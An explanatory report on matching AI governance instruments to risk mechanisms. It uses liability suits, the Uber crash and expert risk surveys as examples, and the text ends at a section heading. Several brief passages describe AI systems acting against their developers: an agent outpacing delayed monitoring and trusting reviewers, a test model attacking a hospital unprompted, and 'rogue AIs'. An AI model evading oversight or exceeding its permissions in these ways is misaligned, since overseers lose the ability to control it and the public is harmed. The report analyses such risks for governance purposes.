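# Matching AI governance instruments to the risks they can reduce

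## Policy instruments, risk mechanisms and how the two come apart

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The definition includes norms and institutions as well as formal rules. A policy instrument is a governance tool (a law, rule, agreement or company practice) meant to reduce a risk by changing what someone does.

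A risk mechanism is the chain of decisions and events through which an AI system causes harm. An instrument can reduce a risk only if it changes something in that chain. In road safety, for example, a speed limit changes how fast drivers choose to go. Even if every driver obeys it, brake lines will rust through as often as before, because those failures result from owners skipping services and garages missing corrosion. An annual inspection can change what owners and garages do, but it doesn't stop drivers from speeding.

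The same gap can exist between an AI law and the harm its sponsors want to prevent. It is harder to see there because several companies and many users usually stand between the law and the harm.

### The families of instrument

Seven families of policy instrument recur in debates about AI, and they differ in whose decisions they influence. Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused. This influences how much a developer (the company that trains a model) or a deployer (the company that builds the model into a product) decides to spend beforehand on preventing harm.

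Controls on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, apply to the firms that make, sell and rent out advanced chips. By restricting those firms, the controls limit what a developer can train. Lawmakers also set thresholds for training compute, usually as a number of arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

Disclosure and incident-reporting rules require developers to tell the public or a government agency how they test their models and what has gone wrong. These reports can influence the customers, investors and regulators who read them. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*.

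Measures on competition include antitrust rules, agreements between rival developers and treaties between states. They affect how fast executives think their company must move to keep up. Safety culture affects whether engineers inside the company speak up when they notice a danger, and whether anyone with the power to stop a launch listens. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) lists whistleblower protection and board oversight among its 23 subcategories of safeguard.

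Release limits govern who may use a model and in what form. The developer's most important release decision is whether to publish the weights, the model's trained parameters, because anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model. Outside defences change what other people and organisations do, without restricting the developer. For example, a hospital that patches its software or a DNA supplier that screens its orders reduces the damage an attacker can do with any model.

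All seven families depend on someone recognising the risk and responding to it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that 32 percent of the top 100 publicly acknowledged no AI risk. The companies that experts held most responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. A company may know more than it publishes, so these figures are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they recognise.

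### The regulatory alignment problem

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) calls the gap between instrument and risk an "alignment problem". AI researchers use the term when an AI system may not pursue what people want from it. In the standard parable, a chief executive who values productivity orders a very powerful system to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system kills people to get raw material. Something went wrong both in translating the value (productivity) into an objective (more paperclips) and in translating that objective into behaviour.

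Guha and colleagues apply the same three steps to law. A legislature holds some value, such as privacy, and writes a regulatory objective to serve it, and companies and others then change their behaviour in response. If the objective does not serve the value, or the behaviour does not meet the objective, they call the failure regulatory mismatch. They use the term value conflict when a rule serves one value at the expense of another and nobody has acknowledged the trade-off. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short Stanford HAI brief for policymakers by the same team, warned that hurried proposals may "distract, fail, or backfire".

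Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding statistical noise, and two numerical settings determine how much protection they get. If a law requires the technique but doesn't specify the settings, a company can comply fully with values so loose that they protect nobody. American employment guidance has a subtler problem. Under its "80 percent rule", a hiring process looks discriminatory if it selects a protected group at less than 80 percent of the majority's rate. Engineers commonly meet the rule by discarding any data that correlates strongly with group membership. If that data is also the best predictor of job performance, the software scores everyone less accurately, and it is hard to call the result fairer.

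The longest example in Guha and colleagues' paper concerns biological weapons. In a 2023 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and got the names of potential pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Proposals to register, license or ban large language models drew on reports of this kind. Guha and colleagues replied that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, that an attacker shut out of large open models could turn to smaller or proprietary ones, and that investigating laboratories outside the industry's voluntary screening consortium might prevent more harm. The Wikipedia comparison covers only the chatbots of 2023, so it does not establish how much the far stronger models of 2026 would help an attacker. The point about laboratories does not depend on that comparison, because an attacker who needs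 synthetic DNA will need it wherever the instructions come from, and a rule about models does not stop a supplier from filling the order.

The clearest example of value conflict is between protecting privacy and detecting discrimination. An agency needs to know who belongs to which group to find out whether an algorithm treats groups differently, but American privacy law requires federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can. When an executive order required assessments of racial equity, 21 of 25 agencies reported that data problems impeded the work.

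### Four regimes and two kinds of feasibility

An instrument aimed at the right decision still fails if nobody can comply with it or enforce it. Guha and colleagues therefore assess the technical and institutional feasibility of four common American proposals, namely disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A proposal is technically feasible if agreed methods exist for doing what the rule demands, and institutionally feasible if government has the staff, knowledge and powers to write and enforce the rule. Guha and colleagues do not consider whether Congress would pass the proposals.

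One engineering example is watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI output. Policymakers like the idea, but experts disagree about whether it works reliably, especially for text. Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can do what policymakers want.

Disclosure here means giving information to the public. Requiring it is harder than it looks, even though the company collects the information and the agency only has to specify what it wants. Some of the information may not exist. Federal guidelines ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts in advance, which they cannot know for certain, and researchers have no agreed measure of how well anyone can explain a model's workings. Someone also has to check the answers. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable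 uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition. Disclosure can also do harm. In several studies, advisers who had revealed a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and their clients felt more uncomfortable about turning it down.

Under registration, developers report to the government, and most proposals would ban unregistered models. The policy's effect depends on which models must register. Size and training compute are convenient proxies for danger, but better algorithms let smaller models do what once required large ones. A model below the threshold at release may also cross it later, after someone trains it further or connects it to other software. Regulators would probably also have to deal with large numbers of models and with evasion. At one count, the sharing site Hugging Face held over 120,000 models. In a sample of clinical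 trials, almost 55 percent broke the rules for reporting results to a federal database, and officials had been reluctant to impose the fines available to them. When the United States banned exports of certain chips, Nvidia designed a slower one that fell below the limit. Registration could also leave the government knowing less than before if it burdens the academic and open-source researchers who supply much of the public knowledge about large models.

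Licensing forbids an activity until the government approves it, so the government needs a standard for approval. Car safety regulators can use crash tests that imitate real collisions. But nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes training it, so a regulator cannot base a test on typical use. Someone must also decide how large an update requires a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration already licenses AI medical devices and had approved 950 by August 2024, but Guha and colleagues doubted that its methods and timelines would suit the most advanced general models. They also doubted that a licensing body could find the staff. Fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

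An audit checks whether a system does what its maker claims or what a standard requires. New York City passed an early law requiring audits of hiring software, then twice postponed enforcement amid requests to clarify what the audit involved. The institutional weakness of auditing is that auditors may lack independence. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds rather than by the firm they inspected. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but outsiders could read the audit only after signing a nondisclosure agreement. Having a federal agency do the audits would remove the conflict of interest, but Guha and colleagues think the work would overwhelm the agency.

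They therefore favour adverse event reporting and outside audits under a supervisory board. The reporting, modelled on how the Food and Drug Administration gathers reports of injuries from drugs and devices, would alert regulators to harms they could not otherwise write rules for. They advise against a single new agency for AI because at least eight federal agencies already regulate parts of it, and they want legislators to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI. For emissions from data centres, for example, they see strong reasons to prefer a general carbon tax to a tax on AI computing.

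Much of the evidence here comes by analogy from securities law, food labels, clinical trials and factory inspections. It shows how such regimes tend to fail, but not that a particular AI law will. *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), a later commentary, agrees on at least one point, describing general-purpose models as a poor fit for rules that rely on fixed categories.

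Guha and colleagues also observe that their four labels overlap. A registration scheme becomes a licensing scheme once the agency can refuse to register an applicant, and a disclosure rule that requires test results can work as an audit. An instrument's name is therefore a weak guide to its effect, and it is safer to ask whose decision the instrument changes.

### Competition as a cause and as a target

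Competition between developers is one cause of AI risk. It can lead to racing, in which developers cut safety work because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Policy partly determines how strong this competition is, sometimes by accident. An expensive licence keeps small firms out and protects large ones, while subsidised compute can bring new firms in. Guha and colleagues mention a study of petrol stations in which compulsory price disclosure weakened competition by making it easier for sellers to coordinate.

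Having fewer rivals would not necessarily make AI safer. Companies may race less in a smaller field, but economic power would be more concentrated, which is itself a harm. *Unmitigated?* found that the largest companies almost never acknowledge competitive dynamics as a risk, although experts rated it among the most severe.

### Five test risks

Five risks serve as test cases for every family of instrument. They differ in who causes the harm, who suffers it and when it becomes apparent.

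| Test risk | Who causes the harm | Who suffers it | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a chatbot user | The developer or deployer of an ordinary product | The user | Often soon, in a case with a name and a date |
| Misuse by an attacker | An outsider who uses a model to do damage | People who may never have dealt with the developer | When the attack comes |
| Loss of control inside a developer | An AI system that acts against its developer's intentions, and staff who do not promptly stop it | The developer first, then possibly anyone | Perhaps before any public release, and perhaps only to insiders |
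| Racing | Several developers, each reacting to the others | Anyone whom the missing safety work would have protected | Later, through some other failure |
| Diffuse social harm, such as lost livelihoods or concentrated power | Many lawful users, with no single culprit | Workers and citizens at large | Over years |

These differences determine which instruments can act on a risk. A court can deal with an injured chatbot user's case because there is a victim, a defendant and an event. It can do much less when a trade disappears because thousands of employers each made a lawful decision. Diffuse social harm also belongs in the set because rule-makers tend to overlook it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that federal documents address security and robustness more often than most socioeconomic risks. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't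 Govern*, judged economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed.

The next step is to trace the five risks to the decisions that cause them, then test each family of instruments against all five. The results go into a coverage table of instruments against risks, which can be used to choose combinations of instruments and find risks that none of them addresses.

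## Tracing a risk to the decisions that cause it

To match an instrument to a risk, an analyst first writes out the chain of events from the risk's causes to the harm, then marks the decision points, where a person or firm could have chosen differently.

The chain is easier to build backwards from the harm. Safety engineers do this in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies to advanced AI. The analyst lists the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that can lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. These controllers may include managers, teams and computer programs. For each instruction a controller can give, the analyst asks how it could become unsafe and what would lead the controller to give it.

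A fatal crash in early 2018, involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, shows how far back we may need to trace the causes of an accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off, a decision that better vision software would not have changed. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

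An analyst can put the same six questions to every decision point. Here they are for the engineers' decision about the brake.

| Question | Answer in the Uber case | Why it matters for the choice of instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Engineers, under pressure from above | The instrument has to reach them or their employer |
| What do they know? | That the brake is off and that this trades away safety | More information will not help people who already know |
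| What do they gain by the risky choice? | A car that looks better to the chief executive | A penalty or reward has to outweigh this gain |
| Who bears the harm? | A stranger on the road | People who do not bear a harm have less reason to prevent it |
| When does it become visible? | To the engineers at once, to the public after the crash | Outsiders can act early only if an insider tells them |
| Can anyone undo it? | The setting, yes; the death, no | Compensation comes too late for the victim, so prevention matters more |

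*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the actors between a silicon chip and a harm into seven groups: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, supporting platforms and end users. These groups are a useful checklist for finding decision points. One company can belong to several groups, so the paper recommends regulating by role.

Tracing a risk to the decisions that cause it does not settle who ought to act. Lawyers often favour placing liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but people disagree about who that is. If a user relies on false medical advice from a chatbot, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the advice.

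### What three classifications bring into view

Several published classifications of AI risk suggest what to look for. Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide the risks into misuse, accident and structure. An analyst thinking about misuse looks at a wrongdoer's motives and access to the technology, while one thinking about accidents looks at an engineer's care and competence. Both assume that one party could greatly reduce the danger by behaving differently. A structural risk would stay about the same if only one party changed its behaviour, because the surrounding incentives would push others into the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

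AI can also change those incentives without malfunctioning. If it helped one state track another's nuclear submarines, for example, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis.

Negligence fits this scheme poorly. Commenters under the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* discussed it as something between misuse and accident. The Uber case also falls between the two, since the engineers switched off the brake on purpose but did not want anyone hurt.

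In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divide the risks into four categories: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. This separates a careless organisation from a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, which helps because the remedies differ. For organisations they suggest audits, information security and several layers of defence, whereas controlling a rogue AI depends more on technical research. In one of their examples of organisational risk, OpenAI researchers tidying some code accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward, and the model learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

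Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that the Challenger space shuttle exploded after the space race had largely faded, and that the Chernobyl reactor faced no pressure from international competition. So an agreement that ended racing between AI developers would not make a careless developer careful. Their scheme covers catastrophes, so it is less useful for an ordinary product that injures one customer.

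The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built it from existing lists in *The AI Risk Repository* and have since expanded it to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The sources attributed 42 percent of risks to AI systems and 38 percent to humans, and placed 62 percent after deployment and 13 percent before it. These figures count the risks described in the documents and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

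Timing is the most useful of the three questions for loss of control inside a developer, because a law that takes effect at public release does not cover anything that happens earlier. The division between human and AI causes is less reliable. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from both together, and an analyst who records "AI" as the cause may overlook the manager who gave the system its permissions.

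The repository also has a separate list of 24 harms. The list helps an analyst check for omissions, but it cannot show which instrument to use, because naming a harm does not identify the decisions that cause it. "Bias" in hiring software, for example, may come from unrepresentative training data or from the developer's choice of objective, and correcting the data will not help if the objective is at fault. Naming a harm is also much easier than acting on it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* found that most mentions of a risk in the federal documents it examined were no more than a few sentences long.

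### The five test risks as chains

Harm to a chatbot user can begin when a company designs the product to hold people's attention. Curl and Rozenshtein describe AI companions that use personalised content and simulated empathy to maximise engagement. A lonely teenager may talk to one for hours. Long conversations can erode a model's safety training, according to *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A chatbot that behaves well in short tests may therefore still give dangerous replies later in a long conversation. In lawsuits over teenage suicides and self-harm, plaintiffs allege that chatbots discouraged users from seeking help from parents or professionals. Often only the company has the usage data, so it is best placed to notice trouble, and outsiders struggle to prove the harm. The developer decides what to reward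 in training and whether to test long conversations, the deployer chooses the engagement features and age limits, and the company decides how to respond when its data show a user in distress.

The decisions that lead to misuse start with the developer, who trains a model with a dangerous ability and decides who may use it. Hendrycks and colleagues recount a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though an attacker would still have needed materials and a way to make the chemicals. If several groups have similar models, the least cautious group can give attackers the ability by publishing its own, even if the others withhold theirs. The risk therefore depends on the developer's decisions about training, access and the security of the weights,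 a supplier's decision to fill an order, a hospital's or company's decision whether to patch its software, and the attacker's decision to attack. The attacker is often the hardest to influence, because he may be anonymous or abroad.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to construct a scenario of loss of control inside a frontier developer. The developer lets an AI agent write code for the company's own systems, with logging, automated monitoring and human review in place. It could still lose control if the agent becomes more capable and nobody strengthens the safeguards to match. Reviewers may come to trust the agent's code too readily. Monitoring runs 30 minutes behind, which may be too slow for an agent that works quickly. The public documents identify someone who can temporarily widen an agent's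 deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. Developers may well have such a person and not disclose it, and the scenario cannot show how often any of this happens. The relevant decisions are who grants the agent its permissions, who writes the rules that the monitoring enforces, how carefully reviewers check the agent's work, and who may halt it.

Racing starts when executives believe a rival is about to get ahead. They shorten testing or move staff from safety to product work, and the rival sees the earlier launch date and does the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses that each side's choices affect how likely the other is to race, so a developer or state that treats the race as inevitable helps bring it about. In an example of the resulting harm from Hendrycks and colleagues, a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security,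 its model leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. Executives may know all this and still decide that caution would put them too far behind while their rivals continue. The decision points are each company's launch date and safety budget, the demands of its board and investors, and governments' choices about whether to bind all competitors to the same rules.

Diffuse social harm has the longest causal chain and the least dramatic steps. An employer replaces some staff with an AI system because it costs less, and competitors follow to keep their prices down. Workers lose income and bargaining power, while the owners of the most capable systems gain money and influence. In some accounts the process ends in gradual disempowerment, where institutions no longer need most people's work or consent. Kolt (2024) observes that the organisations building AI do not bear these harms and so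 have little incentive to prevent them. By the time the harm shows in national statistics, companies may have reorganised around the new systems, and reversing course will be expensive. Employers decide whom to replace and how to treat them, developers decide which products to build, and legislators decide on taxes, labour protection and competition law, but no single employer or developer can change the total harm much.

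### One harm with two mechanisms

Decisions that have little in common can lead to the same harm. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers and harms its patients. A criminal might have used a public model to find a flaw in the hospital's software. Or a developer might have been testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, and someone left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model attacked the hospital without being asked to.

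A developer can counter the criminal by checking who its customers are and blocking suspicious requests, and the police can pursue the offender. None of this helps in the second version, which involves no customer and no criminal intent. Limits on public release don't help either, because the developer has not released the model. The useful measures in that case are isolating the test environment, watching the model closely and giving someone the authority to stop the test.

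If the hospital had patched the flaw, neither attack could have used it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for outside defences of this kind. Defences close to the harm can protect against several mechanisms at once, though each potential victim has to put them in place.

A classification by harm can hide this difference. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had to explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* why their survey listed "weapons and cyberattacks" separately from "dangerous capabilities". The first category requires a human who uses AI as a weapon, while the second also covers harm from a misaligned system or an accident. They accept that the two categories overlap in practice.

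### Which risks experts consider most severe

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of the 24 risks in the MIT repository, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

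The five risks with the highest average severity were almost level.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

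The ranking is better evidence of what informed people fear most than of how likely a catastrophe is. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so different experts may have had different outcomes in mind. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, for a much stricter definition that included 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do, and that subject specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do.

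Competitive dynamics is unusual on this list because it harms people by making other risks worse. An analyst who gave each row its own instrument would therefore count some of the same harm twice. The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent does not show that racing is easier to reduce than the concentration of power. The survey did not specify the safeguards, so each expert could imagine a different set, and risks with higher starting figures had more room to fall.

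The survey is more directly useful on who decides and who bears the harm. Experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues' responsibility rating combines who is able to act, who ought to act and who contributes to the harm. A high score therefore does not show which decision causes a risk, and an analyst still has to trace the steps that lead from decisions to harm.

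### Where tracing goes wrong

A common mistake is to trace a risk only to the last actor, such as the user who gave the harmful instruction or the engineer who made the error. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that analysts who think only in terms of misuse and accidents tend to do this, and so favour ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for offenders. Such measures may be justified, but they leave earlier pressures in place. If Uber had only disciplined the engineers who switched off the brake, their successors would have faced the same pressure from the chief executive and competitors.

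Another mistake is to treat the model as the only place to intervene. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay makes the fullest case against this, criticising regulators and safety institutes for concentrating on model tests, input and output filters, and access to weights. They tend to start with what a model can do and imagine how it could lead to harm, whereas the essay recommends starting with the harm and looking for everything that contributed to it. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people.

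The essay's main AI example is sexual imagery made or shared without the subject's consent. Model developers promised the Biden administration that they would test their models to keep them from producing such images and remove nude images from some training data. Payment companies agreed to help cut off businesses that profit from the images, and the software site GitHub agreed to ban tools designed to make them. A 2025 federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires platforms to remove the images when a victim notifies them. These measures can affect people whom model tests cannot, such as someone who shares a real photograph. Their existence does not show how much abuse each one prevents.

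Saeri and colleagues make a good argument for relying on safeguards in the model. One model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a single safeguard can reduce several risks. They add that, for the most severe harms, users and deployers would act too late or on too small a scale. The essay itself accepts that developers are well placed to act when the model's output is the harm, as with a fake sexual image. The disagreement is mainly about how much model safeguards can achieve alone. They probably achieve less as capable models multiply, as Bernardi and colleagues argue about efforts to control which systems exist and how they spread.

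Causes that lie between firms are the easiest to miss, because no one at any single firm is responsible for them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a system is working properly. Similarly, each developer in an industry may make a defensible decision about its own launch date while testing times shrink everywhere, and each may reduce the hazards in its own product without anyone checking whether total harm has fallen. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may end up holding it.

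An analyst can test whether a risk comes from one firm's decisions by imagining that the firm behaves perfectly. If the harm would still occur at about the same rate, an instrument that changes only that firm's behaviour will do little to reduce it, and the analyst needs one that changes the behaviour of several firms together. Within a country, a legislature or court can impose a common rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that rival states have no such authority above them, so they have to agree on what limits to set, how to monitor them and how to punish violations.

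## Testing what liability can prevent

Liability law prevents harm mainly through what companies expect to pay. Suppose testing a chatbot in long conversations costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million worth of injuries on average. A company that never pays for injuries saves $2 million by skipping the tests. A company that expects to pay for them in full loses $3 million by skipping the tests.

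How much a company expects to pay depends partly on what victims have to prove. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it also has a reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

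Product liability, which covers injuries from defective products, is only partly strict, though lawyers often call it that. The maker of a single faulty item is liable regardless of care. When the complaint is about the design, many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, a victim suing under the bill's design provision would still have to prove that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care. Another provision covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in foreseeable ways.

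Nobody programs a chatbot's individual replies, so a victim can rarely point to a faulty line of code. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual argument, that a feasible alternative design existed, may therefore work poorly for AI. A victim can more easily point to a missing feature, such as an age check.

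### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four tests for choosing between liability and safety regulation. One is whether the company knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it. If it does, liability has an advantage because it lets the company choose its precautions. Another is whether the company could pay for the full harm. If it couldn't, liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay.

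Shavell also asked how likely victims are to sue. They may not if the harm is spread thinly, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to anyone. His last test is administrative cost. Courts spend money only on cases that people bring, usually after a harm, whereas a regulator must supervise careful and careless companies alike. Shavell thought knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favour regulation.

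| Test risk | Does the company know more than a regulator? | Could it pay? | Is a successful suit likely? | Would courts be cheaper than a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a chatbot user | Yes, it holds the conversations | Usually | Suits are common, but the cause is open to dispute | Probably, if courts can group similar cases |
| Misuse by an attacker | Yes about the model, often no about the attacker | For one shooting, yes; for a pandemic, no | Only if someone can trace the attack to the model and the company should have foreseen it | Probably, for rare and limited attacks |
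| Loss of control inside a developer | Yes, often much more | For a small break-in, yes; for a catastrophe, no | Only if outsiders learn what happened | Probably, for small incidents |
| Racing | Each company knows only its own shortcuts | Depends on the failure that results | Not for racing itself | There is no separate case to bring |
| Diffuse social harm | No company sees the total | No company owes the total | Rarely, because the conduct is lawful | No, there would be too many small claims |

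Liability does best in the first row, and most of the suits so far concern harm to users.

### What the Character.AI ruling decided

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

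The case produced the best-known American ruling on AI and product liability, but commentators disagree about what it held. Mealey's, in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025), reported that an AI chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its output is not protected speech. In Winston & Strawn's narrower account, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the app is a product only when the defect lies in its design.

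The text of the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, supports the narrower account. Judge Anne Conway was deciding only whether the case could go forward, so she took Garcia's factual allegations as true. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

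Garcia complained about both the app's design and its content. On design, she complained that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to exclude indecent content. On content, she objected to the sexual conversations and to what the characters said about suicide. Conway added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, which makes the boundary between design and content hard to draw. The ruling gives companies a clear reason to add age checks, but a weaker reason to change what their characters say.

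Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. A later court could decide that it is speech, which would make suits over content much harder to win.

The ruling also let Garcia pursue Google. This may matter more for whether victims get paid, because a small company may be unable to pay for the harm its app does, while its supplier may have plenty of money. Garcia's complaint alleges that Google helped build the underlying model and supplied computing that the startup could not have done without, and that Google's staff had studied the dangers of such models. The district court found these allegations sufficient to treat Google both as the maker of a component and as someone who aided the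 wrong.

No jury ever tested any of this. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on terms that Rinkerman describes as largely undisclosed.

### The suits over ChatGPT

OpenAI faces many more suits than Character Technologies did. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined twelve of them from across California as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, state coordinated proceeding number 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage cases from several counties, which saves work and avoids contradictory rulings. OpenAI supported it, but the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. The order paused every case until the state had assigned a judge.

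The plaintiffs who asked for coordination said OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to remember intimate details, imitate human empathy, flatter users by mirroring their emotions, and keep conversations going. They said these features made people psychologically dependent, and that OpenAI had released the product without reasonable safety testing.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a filing in which the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Futurism quotes the company as also blaming any harm on his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of the product. According to Carrier Management (2025), the family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT the way its makers programmed it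 to work.

The National Law Review notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in the coordinated cases. If the judge agrees, the product liability claims could fail, though negligence claims might survive. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply. It is less clear that the law covers text written by a company's own model.

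Government lawyers have taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

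A state that proves deception generally doesn't also have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so these suits avoid the defence OpenAI uses against the Raine family. But because they challenge a company's safety claims, the company can respond either by making its product safer or by claiming less about its safety.

No American court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT legally caused anyone's death. The rulings so far have been about procedure. In a federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because a related case was under way in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Courthouse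 News. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families suing OpenAI as finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Whether the suits changed the products

Carrier Management reports that "in the wake of the suit" by the Raine family, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for when it detects that a teenager may be in distress. This is weak evidence that lawsuits make companies more careful, because newspapers, legislators and worried parents were pressing OpenAI at the same time.

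It is also hard to tell whether liability prompted Character.AI's changes. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, two months before Garcia's suit. The suit cannot have prompted the change in rating, although fear of one might have. In October 2025, five months after Conway's ruling, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. By then the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots.

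Internal emails and budgets could show whether legal exposure drove these decisions. Plaintiffs can demand such documents before trial, but a settlement usually ends the search and may keep what they have found private.

### Europe's answer to the product question

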